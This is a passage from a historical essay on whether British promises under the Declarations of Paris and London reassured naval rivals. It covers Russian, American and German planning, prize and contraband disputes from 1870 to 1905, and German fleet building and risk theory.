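Geography also made British legal restraint less important to Russia. Russia exported large amounts of grain, which neutral ships could carry safely under the Declaration unless Britain imposed an effective blockade. But most Russian seaborne exports had to pass through the narrow exits of the Baltic and the Black Sea. Britain and France had blockaded Russian ports in the Crimean War, and Britain could try to do so again without breaking any rule. A Russian official could therefore have expected Britain to obey the law fully and still have planned on losing most of this trade.

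The jurist Fyodor Martens is an obvious source on Russian legal opinion. According to press reports, his 1907 speech at The Hague defended the right of capture in general and did not mention British good faith. We cannot infer trust from that silence, because his government was about to settle its quarrels with Britain and he had good reason to be polite.

So far, the Russian case supports only the conclusion that Russia intended to attack British trade by means it could call lawful. Whether Russia trusted Britain remains an open question, because only the Russian naval staff's war plans and Martens's other writings could show what either expected of the British.

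### The American naval code

Britain had no obligations to the United States under the Declaration of Paris, so American planners had to consider Britain's promises mainly for wars in which their own country was neutral. Their papers are more informative about how they thought a legal promise would affect the navy that made it.

Captain Charles Stockton, the president of the Naval War College, wrote the US Navy's code of 1900, which Root later offered as a basis for discussion at London. Stockton modelled it on the Union army's code of 1863. According to Crawford, the navy's code allowed American warships to capture enemy merchant ships, except coastal fishing boats. Stockton noted that the government should leave out the articles on capture if it ever offered the code to other countries, because American diplomats were trying to abolish capture by agreement.

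This was less hypocritical than it sounds, because the United States was offering to give up capture if others did the same, and it meant to keep the right until they accepted. But the arrangement shows that the navy did not intend to give up the right first.

Officers at the college reviewed the code in the summer of 1903. George Grafton Wilson, who reported their conclusions in *International Law Discussions* (1903), objected, as Root later did, that the code bound the US Navy but no possible enemy. He also noted that some of its articles went beyond anything other states had accepted.

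The officers unanimously recommended that the government call an international conference, offer the code as a draft, and meanwhile withdraw the order so that American delegates would be "unrestrained". The Navy Department withdrew it in February 1904. The Naval War College Archives' *Charles H. Stockton papers* give a different reason, that foreign governments had questioned whether the president should have approved such a code. Wilson, whose report is closer to the event, mentioned no such objection and wrote that the code had received "careful and approving attention abroad", so the officers' own explanation is more convincing.

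The officers imagined an enemy who fully obeyed international law and still gained an advantage, because the United States had promised to do less than the law allowed. Their reasoning did not depend on other navies cheating. They objected to restraint without reciprocity, but still wanted a code that bound everyone.

The same American officers had just advised their own navy to abandon limits it had adopted alone, and they would presumably have expected Britain to think along similar lines. Britain had something to lose by breaking a promise that other powers had matched, such as the neutral-flag rule. The officers would have had little reason to expect a limit that Britain adopted alone to last.

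### Mahan and the right of capture

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the most influential naval writer of the period, wanted the United States to abandon its campaign for the immunity of private property. Although he is best known for arguing that battle fleets, not raiders, decide naval wars, he never thought attacks on trade were useless. In an 1890 plan for war with Britain, he proposed arming every American ship that was fast enough and sending it to attack British commerce. As Crawford explains, Mahan hoped that the enemy would disperse its fleet to hunt the raiders, so that the concentrated American fleet could defeat what was left.

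In a letter to the *New York Times* in November 1898, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, Mahan compared goods in transit to money in circulation, the "life-blood of national prosperity". He argued that if a navy stopped the goods from moving, they became as useless as money hidden in a stocking. He also rejected the claim that private ownership made a cargo innocent, since trade paid for the enemy's war whoever owned the goods.

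Mahan also thought capture was humane, because economic pressure could end a war with fewer deaths in battle. The Union had blockaded the Confederacy in the American Civil War, and he believed that no single cause had done more to defeat it than the destruction of its trade. He wanted civilians to feel a war "in purse as well as sorrow", which he expected to shorten it.

*Mare Imperium* (Donahue 2020), a dissertation on American ideas about the freedom of the seas, traces Mahan's attempts to change government policy. Mahan accepted that immunity for private property at sea had made sense in 1856, when the United States had a huge merchant fleet and almost no navy. By 1898 most of its ocean-going merchant ships had gone, and after the war with Spain it had colonies in the Pacific that needed a larger navy. In a 1904 letter to President Theodore Roosevelt he wrote that the question was "one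 of expediency", and he thought immunity no longer served American interests.

Personal gain does not explain why naval officers held this view, since Congress had abolished prize money, the share of a captured ship's value that went to its captors, in 1899. Stockton, by then an admiral, made a similar argument in 1907. He noted that British strategists had begun to think Britain would have to make peace if it lost control of the sea, because it imported so much of its food. American food supplies were nearly impossible to cut off. He concluded that the right of capture might prevent wars.

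Roosevelt and his ministers disagreed with Mahan in public. Roosevelt called for immunity in his message to Congress of December 1903, and Congress endorsed it in April 1904, less than three months after the navy had withdrawn its own code. In private the government was less sure. When Mahan wrote to Elihu Root in 1906, Root admitted to "serious personal doubts" about the policy but was reluctant to drop a position the country had held for so long. He passed Mahan's letter on, and it reached the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy's civilian leaders.

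The General Board agreed with Mahan that the policy of immunity came from the navy's "historical weakness". It did not reject immunity outright, but it warned that the United States would give up a military advantage. American ships carried less trade than before, while possible enemies had large merchant fleets that the US Navy could attack. The board's advice was based on whose shipping was more vulnerable and had little to do with whether other countries would keep an agreement.

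Roosevelt still refused to change the policy after Mahan met him in July 1906. Mahan then wrote to him about Germany, which he knew worried the president more than Britain did. Mahan argued that Britain lay across the sea routes to Germany, so the power to stop German trade was among the strongest weapons "that the English speaking peoples have". He acknowledged that British and American interests were not identical but thought they coincided here.

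Mahan also lobbied the British by publishing articles in their press and arranging for a senior Foreign Office official to give one of his essays to the British delegates to The Hague. One delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, quoted him there. Donahue credits this lobbying with turning Britain against the American proposal, but that seems to overstate Mahan's influence, because Britain had resisted the same idea since the 1850s.

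Mahan's lobbying, however, suggests he feared that a treaty on immunity would at least delay or weaken British pressure on German trade. If he had thought that Britain would ignore the treaty as soon as it went to war with Germany, he would have had little reason to stop it from signing. The General Board's warning that the United States would give up an advantage likewise makes sense only if the board expected the navy to obey the rule.

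Aube and Mahan both believed that attacking an enemy's trade meant attacking the source of its strength. Aube concluded that no treaty would prevent such attacks, so he could largely ignore the law in his planning. Mahan took treaties seriously enough to spend years opposing one. His fear of being bound is some of the better evidence that a naval strategist believed legal limits would restrain Britain, although he hoped Britain would avoid such limits.

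### British law or American power

Mahan respected treaties but did not want to rely on them for American safety. In his 1898 letter he said the United States should "hold over the heads of a possible enemy the chance of serious injury" to the enemy's trade. Roosevelt had similar instincts. According to Donahue, as assistant secretary of the navy in 1897–98 he held that international agreements were essentially worthless unless the United States had the force to guarantee its interests. As president he asked for immunity and a larger navy at the same time.

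Britain was also becoming a less likely enemy for the United States. Donahue notes that by 1902 Britain had almost entirely abandoned its positions in the Caribbean because it needed its ships closer to home as the German navy grew. The United States replaced it as the leading power there. This improved relations for reasons unrelated to maritime law, so the decline in American suspicion of Britain, like the decline in French suspicion after 1904, is not evidence that British legal restraint reassured rivals.

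The law still had a place in American naval education. The Naval War College devoted its 1909 annual volume, *International Law Topics*, to the Declaration of London, with chapters on blockade, contraband and the destruction of neutral prizes. Officers would have needed to know these rules whether they expected Britain to respect them or planned to protest when it broke them.

Historians usually say that the Senate consented to the Declaration in April 1912, but the United States never completed its ratification. Consent would have been no better evidence of trust than the signature, because a senator could want rules that favoured neutral exporters and still doubt that a desperate Britain would obey them.

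The American government did not assume in 1914 that Britain would follow the unratified Declaration of London. Two days after Britain entered the war, Secretary of State William Jennings Bryan had American ambassadors ask the belligerents whether they would apply it. Germany and Austria-Hungary agreed on condition that their enemies did too. Britain insisted on its own changes, and Robert Lansing, then acting secretary of state, expressed disappointment in September. Bryan's prompt inquiry suggests that Washington was not confident of British restraint, though a careful government might have asked anyway.

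The United States could still retaliate by withholding exports and loans or, in the extreme case, by going to war. The German planners of 1912 had counted on that power when they hoped for American grain. Coogan (1981), in *The End of Neutrality*, used public and private records from both sides of the Atlantic to argue that Woodrow Wilson's policy early in the war favoured Britain so heavily that the United States lost its legal status as a neutral.

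If Coogan is right, the United States had the means to punish Britain for breaking the rules, and President Wilson chose not to use them. Anyone who had hoped before the war that a strong neutral would enforce British promises therefore had to predict what a future American government would want, as well as what it could do. In 1912 nobody in Berlin or Washington could know that Wilson would be president during the war or that he would prefer a British victory. His later choice is also not evidence of what American naval officers had expected. Those who wrote about capture before the war had mostly planned to rely on their own ships, and they gave little sign that they would rely on British law if they lacked those ships.

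## How the rules fared in wars and crises, 1870–1905

Governments quarrelled over maritime law in four wars between 1870 and 1905. Britain was neutral in three of them, so those quarrels mostly show whether other powers felt bound by the rules. In the fourth, the South African War, Britain was a belligerent with the power to stop neutral ships, which was the position that worried its rivals.

### The Franco-German War, 1870–71

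In July 1870, as its war with France began, Prussia announced that its warships would not capture French merchant ships unless they carried contraband or tried to break a blockade. This was the immunity of private property that Marcy had proposed in 1856, but Prussia offered it without asking France to do the same. French cruisers went on capturing German merchant ships. In January 1871 Prussia gave notice that it was withdrawing the exemption.

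Prussia gave up little by making the promise, because the French fleet was much larger and Prussian warships could rarely get to sea to capture anything. Prussia also stood to gain from it in the long run. Lemnitzer finds that Prussia and Austria had hoped to use the continental wars of the 1860s to set a precedent for reforming maritime law to benefit second-rate naval powers. The offer of 1870 looks like another attempt.

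Prussia also issued a decree on 24 July 1870 inviting shipowners to provide vessels and crews for a volunteer force that would attack French warships. According to Lemnitzer, the premium for sinking a warship ranged from 15,000 to 50,000 thalers, depending on its size. France complained to Britain that this was privateering under another name. The British government's lawyers disagreed, because the crews would serve under naval discipline. The force never went into action, but Russia's Volunteer Fleet relied on a similar legal argument eight years later.

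The threat to leave the Declaration of Paris almost certainly came from Prussia. Lemnitzer calls it the first serious challenge to the Declaration by a great power and traces it to disputes over French violations of maritime law. He bases his account of the escalation on newly discovered letters by Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian prime minister. In October 1870 a French cruiser burned two German merchant ships with British-owned goods aboard, an act that was certainly hard to reconcile with the Declaration. A French court later refused to compensate the owners.

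Prussia would have hurt itself by leaving the Declaration of Paris, since the neutral-flag rule let neutral ships carry German goods past the French navy. The threat makes more sense as a way to pressure neutrals, above all Britain, which profited most from the rules and might press France to save them. Prussia never carried out the threat, but Lemnitzer thinks the escalation made it almost impossible to reform the system later.

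Other governments could learn from this war that a promise made without reciprocity might last only six months. The American officers who asked their navy to withdraw its code in 1903 worried about the same kind of one-sided restraint. The war provided other governments with almost no evidence about British promises, because Britain only gave legal opinions and received complaints.

### French rice, 1885

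In February 1885, while at war with China, France declared rice contraband. The measure applied to Chinese ports north of Canton. Roustan, the French minister in Washington, notified the American government on 20 February that the navy would begin enforcing it on the 26th (*Mr. Roustan to Mr. Frelinghuysen*). He explained that France had allowed the delay to give time to warn neutral merchants.

Britain objected that a belligerent could not decide for itself what was contraband. In *Earl Granville to M. Waddington*, Granville, the foreign secretary, accepted that a French prize court should be the first to judge any seizure, but wrote that Britain would not consider itself bound by a ruling that upheld the French claim.

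The French also argued that some of the rice was tribute to the imperial court in Peking and that France could seize at least that part. Granville replied that the Declaration of Paris protected enemy property under a neutral flag unless it was contraband, so the rice was safe in a British ship even if it belonged to the Chinese government. Britain was now protecting its own shipowners with the concession it had made in 1856. The reply did not settle the matter, because the Declaration did not define contraband and France said that rice was contraband.

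The French ambassador in London, William Waddington, also quoted a British minister against Britain. In a memorandum during the South African War, the Lord Chancellor recalled that Waddington had cited an 1854 speech to the House of Commons. In that speech, the Attorney-General had listed provisions among the goods that could be contraband because they helped an enemy to keep fighting.

Thomas McKinnon Wood, a Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in 1911 that Britain had protested without success, that Russia had refused to accept the French view in principle, and that Germany had acquiesced in it (Hansard, 1911). France had not needed to seize any rice. Wood added two days later that fear of capture seemed to have stopped the shipments altogether (Hansard, 1911). The only British case reported to the Foreign Office was that of the *Amoy*, whose owners delayed her departure from Shanghai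 to unload 5,000 bags of rice.

A belligerent could therefore stop a trade just by announcing that it would, without having to defend a seizure in court. Neutral governments could protest, but they could not make shipowners risk their ships. In a statement prepared in 1908 for the London conference, France still held that its government could declare food for civilians contraband if circumstances required.

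Germany's acceptance of the French action against Chinese rice in 1885 is surprising, given how much Germany later wanted food to pass freely. But Bismarck was on good terms with the French government and had little reason to strain relations over rice. His decision weakened any later German claim that the law had always protected civilian food.

### Food for the Boers

In October 1899 Britain went to war with two Boer republics in southern Africa, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. Neither had a coast, so goods from overseas reached them by rail from Lourenço Marques, a port on Delagoa Bay in Portuguese Mozambique. Campbell reports in *Contraband of War and Neutral Ports* that the British commander, General Redvers Buller, wanted to blockade the port, but that the government recognised it could not lawfully blockade a neutral harbour.

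Britain dealt with Portugal by agreement instead. The Foreign Office told the government's lawyers on 23 October that Portugal had promised to stop arms from reaching the Transvaal and "not to proclaim neutrality during the war". A Portuguese declaration of neutrality would have restricted British warships in Portuguese ports. Britain also renewed its old commitment to protect the Portuguese colonies, so Portugal was not simply bullied into the agreement. Still, Portugal was the weakest neutral in the dispute, and it gave up some of the ordinary duties and rights of neutrality before any stronger neutral had lost a cargo.

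British departments disagreed about what the navy should do with other countries' ships. Graham, in *Colonial Office to Foreign Office*, described the muddle in a memorandum. On 11 October the Colonial Office told the governors of the Cape and Natal to search British ships but no foreign ones, and on the 13th it told them to search no ships. The Foreign Office had not heard of the second decision, and that same day it suggested to the Admiralty that the navy could bring in a neutral ship if there were reasonable grounds to believe that her contraband was going to the enemy through a neutral port. The Admiralty sent this on to its admiral the next day.

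Food was the most sensitive cargo. According to Frei, the government put food on its list of conditional contraband but dropped the plan when the Law Officers, its senior legal advisers, objected. They had already warned on 20 October that seizing neutral ships for carrying provisions would raise "in the most acute form" questions the government wanted to avoid. They advised that food could be contraband only if it was in fact on its way to the enemy's forces, and that any wider doctrine would be against Britain's interests.

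The Lord Chancellor was less certain that the law gave a fixed answer. He pointed out that Britain had seized all provisions bound for French ports in 1793 and 1795, and that both Britain and the United States had been inconsistent. In his view, each country had "applied the doctrine to its own interests at the time". He did see an underlying principle, which was whether the food would really help the enemy's army. But he was the head of the British judiciary, and a German official who had read his admission of inconsistency would have found it hard to rely on British doctrine in a larger war.

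British ships carrying American flour from New York to Delagoa Bay tested the policy almost at once. Campbell's *Trading with the Enemy* explains that Britain justified stopping them by saying that British subjects had broken a British law against trade with the enemy. It did not claim that the food was contraband. In *Mr. Choate to Mr. Hay*, the American ambassador informed Washington that Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, had told him the owners could have their flour back once they proved it was theirs. Britain avoided both a quarrel with a powerful neutral and a precedent that an enemy might use against Britain's own food supply.

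### The German mail steamers

Britain was much less careful with German ships. In early December 1899 Rear Admiral Sir Robert Harris reported that the *Bundesrath*, a German mail steamer, had left Aden for Delagoa Bay. He wrote that ammunition was "suspected but none ascertained" and that some of her passengers were probably going to fight for the Boers. On 29 December the cruiser *Magicienne* brought her into Durban.

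Berlin demanded the ship's immediate release. Her Hamburg owners gave an assurance that she carried no contraband, and Campbell notes that they had earlier unloaded suspect goods at other ports to avoid trouble. British officers found sugar, railway sleepers and small trucks. They also thought it suspicious that the crew had moved the cargo during the chase, so the ship went to the prize court for a full search.

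Two more seizures followed within days. The cruiser *Thetis* brought the *Herzog* into Durban on 6 January. London had ordered on 1 January that no other German mail steamer should be stopped on suspicion alone, but according to Hansard (1900), the order had not reached the cruisers in time. The *Herzog* was carrying the Portuguese governor of Zambezia and three medical expeditions, two of them from recognised Red Cross societies.

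The third ship, the *General*, was stopped at Aden, thousands of miles from the fighting. British sailors and a hundred hired labourers searched her hold day and night, and did not finish reloading the cargo until 10 January. The Law Officers privately thought that if the German account was accurate, the Aden officials could not be defended, because captors had no right to unload a ship without a court order. In that case, they recommended an apology and compensation.

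The two governments also argued about the law. The German ambassador, Count Hatzfeldt, claimed that trade between neutral ports could never include contraband. He cited the British Admiralty's own prize manual of 1866, which treated a ship's destination as conclusive evidence of where her cargo was going. Under that rule, the *Bundesrath*'s cargo counted as bound for Portuguese territory and no further.

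The Law Officers (1900) advised Salisbury that the manual had been adequate for Britain's earlier wars but was "not correct" for a war against a state whose only access to the sea ran through a neutral port. The right to seize contraband depended on where it was really going. If it already belonged to the enemy or was addressed to an enemy agent in Lourenço Marques, Britain could seize it. If it was honestly addressed to a neutral merchant there, Britain ordinarily could not, even though he might later sell it to the Boers.

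This was a reasonable legal position. Italian judges had taken a similar one in 1896, and the Law Officers could cite the jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli, who had taught at Heidelberg. In the Declaration of London, Britain later secured much the same rule for enemies without a coast. But a foreign shipowner who had relied on the published manual would have learned in January 1900 that the British government no longer thought it stated the law correctly.

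Britain found no contraband and released the *General* on 7 January, the *Herzog* on the 9th and the *Bundesrath* about nine days later. According to Campbell's summary of the settlement, Britain accepted in principle that it owed compensation and offered to arbitrate any claims that could not otherwise be settled. It agreed not to search ships at Aden or anywhere as far from the war, and provisionally not to search German mail steamers on suspicion alone. That September, the Auckland Star's *Seizure of German Vessels* (1900) carried a report from Hamburg that Britain was paying £87,500 for the three ships.

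### How the seizures helped the fleet

The affair caused great anger in Germany. In Hamburg, members of the Chamber of Commerce demanded measures to protect German trade. On 19 January the foreign secretary, Bernhard von Bülow, set out the German demands in the Reichstag. He repeated Hatzfeldt's claim that trade between neutral ports could not include contraband. He also reported that Britain had expressed regret, and said he hoped its navy would not again act against German ships in an "unfriendly and precipitate manner".

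In the same speech, Bülow admitted that not all states accepted his legal claim, and gave this as one reason for reserving the point for later. He also recognised that belligerents had the right to stop neutral ships, examine their papers and seize contraband. Germany's official complaint therefore accepted Britain's basic right and objected to how roughly Britain had used it, how far from the war, and on what evidence.

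Twenty days later Alfred von Tirpitz opened the Reichstag debate on a bill to enlarge the navy. He cited recent events as the case for a stronger fleet, according to the Karlsruher Zeitung's *Die Flottengesetz-Novelle vor dem Reichstag* (1900). The seizures were an ideal example for the bill's supporters because British cruisers had taken German ships into port while the ships were on lawful business. Historians of the German navy usually credit the affair with helping the government win public support for the Navy Law that passed in June.

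The seizures gave the German government a grievance, but they did not cause its decision to build a larger fleet. Kaiser Wilhelm II had publicly called for a strong fleet in October 1899, and Bülow had defended naval expansion in the Reichstag on 11 December, eighteen days before the *Bundesrath* reached Durban.

The episode was also an odd argument for battleships, since German diplomats had freed all three ships in under three weeks, and obtained new limits on British searches, without a large fleet. But the outcome alone could not settle whether Germany needed one. Supporters of the fleet could answer that Britain had given way only because much of its army was in South Africa and the war was going badly, and that a navy strong enough to hurt Britain would have made British captains more cautious from the start.

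The affair is therefore limited evidence that British self-restraint failed to reassure rivals. Britain had not broken the Declaration of Paris, since it had kept the right to search for contraband. German merchants learned that a British captain could obey the Declaration and still hold up a mail steamer for three weeks over a cargo of sugar and railway equipment. Because the Declaration left so much to the judgement of naval officers, it could do little to calm shipowners, even if they fully expected Britain to keep it.

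### The Russo-Japanese War, 1904–05

When Russia went to war with Japan in 1904, it declared coal and cotton absolute contraband and listed various foods as contraband whether they were meant for soldiers or civilians. Russia had rejected the same kind of claim from France in 1885. British merchants trading with the Far East now complained that the list had "paralysed" their business.

Russia also used its Volunteer Fleet, the passenger steamers it had kept since 1878 for conversion into cruisers. On 13 July one of them seized the *Malacca*, a British liner, in the Red Sea and sent her off with a Russian prize crew. Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, told the Lords that she carried about 4,000 tons of cargo, of which only 23 tons were munitions, and that these belonged to the British government and were going to its dockyards in Hong Kong and Singapore (Hansard, 1904).

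Lansdowne based his protest mainly on how the Russian steamer had left the Black Sea. If she was a warship, she had broken European treaties by passing through the Dardanelles. If she had passed as a peaceful merchant ship, it was "intolerable" for her to become a warship soon afterwards and attack neutral trade. Russia had no good answer in either case, and Lansdowne did not have to say whether a converted merchant ship was a privateer.

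Russia gave way on these captures. It released the *Malacca* at Algiers on 27 July, let two other British steamers go, ordered the volunteer ships to make no more such captures and agreed to withdraw them from the Red Sea. It then lost touch with one of these ships, which stopped a British steamer off South Africa in late August. Russia explained that its new orders had evidently not reached the ship. The Spectator (1904) reported that the Russian government asked Britain to deliver the orders, and that two British cruisers left the Cape to look for it.

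Britain had less success over the *Knight Commander*, a British steamer sailing from Hoboken to Japan. Warships from Vladivostok stopped her, took off her crew after what Lansdowne called a very perfunctory examination, and sank her with two shells. He told the Lords that no theory of international law allowed a naval officer to destroy a neutral ship on his own authority, even if she carried contraband. In August the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, said that Britain had obtained the substance of its demands in the other disputes. But the Auckland Star's *The Russian Seizures* (1904) shows him still having to insist that the Russian allegations did not justify sinking her.

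Russia retreated on contraband after weeks of negotiation. It reclassified the disputed foods as conditional contraband after Britain and the United States protested, and Frei says it also removed coal and cotton from its list of absolute contraband. Russia had practical reasons to give way, since it was losing to Japan, Britain was Japan's ally, and the British government was considering whether to stop Russian warships from taking on coal. British power explains the retreat at least as well as respect for the law does.

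While Britain was protesting loudly as a neutral in 1904, its officials discussed proposing a neutral zone in which no belligerent could search ships for contraband. The zone would have protected British merchants, but Frei reports that officials abandoned the idea because it could have serious consequences when Britain was a belligerent. Britain would not give up the right to do some of what it was protesting against in a later war.

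### Britain as a belligerent

The disputes over food show how often a government's reading of the law changed with its position in a war.

| State | As a neutral | As a belligerent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Protested against the French claim in 1885 and the Russian claim in 1904 | Seized all provisions bound for French ports in 1793 and 1795; in 1899–1900 claimed only food meant for the enemy's forces |
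| Russia | Rejected the French claim in principle in 1885 | Listed food without distinction in 1904, then narrowed the claim |
| France | No comparable food dispute in these four wars | Declared rice contraband in 1885 and kept the right to do so again |
| Germany | Accepted the French claim in 1885; denied in 1900 that any trade between neutral ports could include contraband | No comparable food dispute in these four wars |

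Of these powers, only Britain, in 1899, held back on food while it was fighting. A German who wanted to believe in British restraint could point to that. But restraint was easy against the Boers, who had no ports to blockade and no merchant fleet to capture. Britain could cut them off from food more effectively by defeating them on land. It had little to gain from seizing neutral flour and a good deal to lose by annoying the United States, so an opportunistic government would have made the same choice as one that respected the law.

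Germany imported far more food, so Britain would have much more to gain by stopping those imports in a war with it. The Law Officers had also shown how a respectable lawyer could set aside a published British rule when a war had an unfamiliar geography, and the next war was likely to be unfamiliar too.

The *Bundesrath* settlement was even less useful as a guide to a war with Germany. Britain had released the ship and paid for the delay because Germany, then a neutral great power, complained. If Germany were the enemy, only the United States, which had got its flour back in 1900, could make a comparable protest.

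## What rivals built

German officials doubted that Britain would spare their trade in a long war, but they may have built battleships for other reasons. Governments announced their naval programmes in advance, so we can compare what they built with the dates of the British promises. If the promises of 1856 and 1909 reassured Britain's rivals, those rivals should have built less after each one, and more after the House of Lords rejected the Naval Prize Bill in December 1911.

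The purpose of the ships is much harder to establish. Arthur Balfour, the former British prime minister, made this point about Germany in an article quoted in Hurd and Castle's *German Sea-Power* (1913). He wrote that the German navy could be used for attack as well as defence, and that "no mere analysis" of the preparations would show which its builders intended.

### Building before and after the promises

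France and Britain signed the Declaration of Paris in the middle of a long naval competition that, as Hobson explains, France eventually lost. Two years later, in 1858, France began building the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going ironclad. Whatever French ministers thought of the neutral-flag rule, it did not stop them from challenging the Royal Navy at great expense.

The other rivals' shipbuilding is even weaker evidence about 1856. The peace treaty barred Russia from keeping a fleet in the Black Sea, so low Russian building there need not reflect trust in Britain. The United States had a small navy and expanded it in 1861 to fight the Confederacy. Germany was not yet a single state, and Prussia's small navy had grown out of a fleet that the Frankfurt assembly created in 1848 to fight Denmark. Comparing ship counts from 1856 with later ones would also show little, because armoured steamships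 had made wooden fleets obsolete by 1870.

The years around the Declaration of London are easier to compare. The table counts new capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers.

| State | 1907 | 1908 | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (annual programme) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| France (laid down) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Russia (laid down) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
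| United States (authorised by Congress) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These counts use the dates that naval reference works usually give for each ship, not a single official series. The rows also measure slightly different things, since a government could approve a ship many months before a yard began building it. Spending is even harder to compare because each country's naval budget covered different items. Germany's naval budget rose by roughly half between 1907 and 1911, but some of the increase paid for bigger ships.

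The ten powers signed the Declaration of London in February 1909. Germany and the United States kept to their 1908 pace. Russia began four battleships that June, while France began none in 1909 and two in each of the next two years. After the Lords' vote, France and Russia built more, but the German and American programmes shrank. From these dates and numbers alone, one might conclude that Parliament had calmed Berlin by rejecting the Declaration.

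Each country had its own reasons for building what it did. France and Russia were by then on good terms with Britain and were not building mainly against it. Russia was replacing the fleet it had lost to Japan, and it had Germany to consider in the Baltic and the Ottoman Empire in the Black Sea. In the United States, many of the Democrats who took control of the House of Representatives in 1911 wanted fewer battleships. Germany followed a building timetable that the Reichstag had approved in 1908.

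### The German Navy Laws

Most parliaments voted money for warships year by year. Tirpitz persuaded the Reichstag to fix by law the size of the fleet and the age at which each ship had to be replaced. A later Reichstag could change the programme only by passing another law.

| Law or amendment | Battleships planned | Large cruisers planned | Building rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 19 | 12 | Nine additional large ships over six years |
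| 1900 | 38 | 14 | About three large ships a year |
| 1906 | 38 | 20 | Three a year |
| 1908 | 38 | 20 | Four a year until 1911, then two a year until 1917 |
| 1912 | 41 | 20 | Two a year, with the extra battleships added |

The large cruisers of the early laws became battle cruisers, so the final total matches the 61 capital ships that Hurd and Castle expected Germany to have in 1920. In his memoirs, excerpted in German History in Documents and Images as *England and the German Fleet*, Tirpitz (1920) counted only two new ships in 1912. He wrote that the government had dropped a third during negotiations influenced by a visit to Berlin by the British war minister, Lord Haldane. The law itself provided for three but set no date for the third.

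In 1908 the Reichstag cut a ship's service life from 25 years to 20, which permanently raised the rate at which German yards would build modern ships by about a quarter. A fleet of 58 capital ships needs about 2.3 replacements a year if each lasts 25 years, and 2.9 if each lasts 20. Tirpitz, defending himself against Germans who blamed the fleet for the war, wrote that the 1908 amendment added no ships and that the 1906 amendment only restored six cruisers the Reichstag had refused in 1900. His account is true of the fleet's total size but misleading about the rate of building.

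The Declaration of Paris cannot explain when this expansion began, because it had been in force for more than forty years by 1898 and Germany had kept a small navy for most of that time. Hobson notes that in 1873 the elder Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, wanted the navy only to prevent landings, hamper a close blockade and protect coastal towns from bombardment. The same four rules were still in force when Germany planned a fleet of 38 battleships.

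The Declaration of London came too late to affect Germany's rate of four new ships a year. According to Tirpitz, German parties were already competing to champion a naval amendment in the summer of 1907, while the Hague conference was sitting. The Reichstag had passed it before the delegates met in London in December 1908. Because the amendment set the rate, the government did not have to reconsider it each year in light of British promises.

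Tirpitz asked for the naval amendment of 1912 before the Lords' vote, although the amendment came after it. He says that he went to Berlin in the autumn of 1911 and told the chancellor that Germany had suffered a diplomatic defeat over Morocco and had to remedy it with a naval amendment. That July, Germany had sent a gunboat to Agadir in Morocco, and David Lloyd George, a senior British minister, had responded with a public warning. Tirpitz wanted above all to keep a third squadron permanently in service, so that the arrival of new recruits would no longer cripple the fleet each autumn.

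In his account of the three amendments, Tirpitz mentions British hostility, the age of the ships and the cost of matching the new British *Dreadnought* type, but neither Declaration. His memoirs are a poor guide to his motives, but he had every reason in 1920 to blame Britain, and a broken or rejected promise would have been convenient to cite.

### Risk theory

Tirpitz justified the fleet of 1900 with what became known as risk theory. The government set it out in a memorandum attached to the Navy Bill, which Hurd and Castle reprint. The theory held that Germany's fleet could be smaller than the largest navy in the world, as long as it could damage that navy so badly, even in defeat, that the winner would be left weaker than other naval powers. Britain had to keep ships all over the world, while Germany could concentrate its own in the North Sea. In theory, a British government that understood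 the risk would avoid war and might offer Germany concessions. German planners generally thought a fleet about two-thirds as strong as Britain's would be enough.

This depends on how fleets fight. Suppose Britain has 60 battleships, and Germany and a third power have 40 each. If the British and German fleets sink each other's ships one for one, Britain wins with 20 left, but the third power then outnumbers it two to one, so the threat to Britain is real.

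But a larger fleet can concentrate more guns on each enemy ship, and it suffers less as the enemy's ships go down. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914, a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. If the ships are equally good, the winner's survivors are the square root of the difference between the two squares:

√(60² − 40²) ≈ 45

Britain would lose about 15 ships and still outnumber the third power.

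The German fleet does much better in this model if the British fleet is divided. If 40 German ships meet 30 British ships and then the other 30, they destroy the first group, and only about 14 ships of the second group survive. Risk theory therefore depended heavily on Britain keeping its fleet scattered. From 1904 Admiral Fisher began to concentrate it in home waters. Britain's agreements with France and Russia also made it less likely that either would exploit British losses, and Britain could build more ships. The model leaves out mines, torpedoes and differences in gunnery, but these would have to favour Germany strongly for the argument to hold.

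Hobson considers Tirpitz's approach irrational. He sees "glaring" contradictions in German naval thought between a military idea of sea power, concerned with fighting a war, and a political idea, in which a fleet made its owner a world power. He thinks Germany's peculiar institutions let both ideas survive inside the navy and let the political one become the most important part of German foreign policy around 1900.

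Maritime law had little place in Tirpitz's risk theory. If the German fleet deterred Britain from going to war, German trade would be safe without a treaty, and if deterrence failed, a treaty protecting grain in Dutch ships would not protect the fleet. Rules on contraband also gave Germans who feared a surprise attack little reason to feel reassured. Tirpitz remembered this fear as particularly strong after February 1905, when Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said in a speech that the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read in the newspapers that war had been declared. The Kaiser and others then pressed for a much larger fleet, and Tirpitz says he offered to resign to stop them from forcing an amendment on him too early.

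### Which motives a treaty could have reached

Historians and contemporaries have offered several other explanations for the German fleet. Hurd and Castle, writing to explain German motives to British readers, cited a long-standing wish for colonies and proud memories of the Hanseatic League, the medieval alliance of north German trading towns. They thought Germany had shipping and trade worth protecting, but that its naval policy had gone far beyond what that required.

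Hobson gives more weight to the navy as an institution, whose officers wanted public recognition and a larger share of the budget. In his view, naval propagandists invented political uses for battle fleets that had little to do with the fleets' wartime tasks but were very useful for persuading taxpayers.

Mahan's theories of sea power reached Germany in the early 1890s, and Hobson thinks they influenced strategy more directly there than anywhere else. But the German navy's Torpedo Section, which Tirpitz led for twelve years, had begun to develop squadron tactics by the end of the 1880s, so the navy was already partly prepared for Mahan's ideas. At home, the Navy League, a mass organisation, kept up public pressure for a larger fleet, and by 1907 the Liberals and the centre parties both wanted credit for strengthening the navy.

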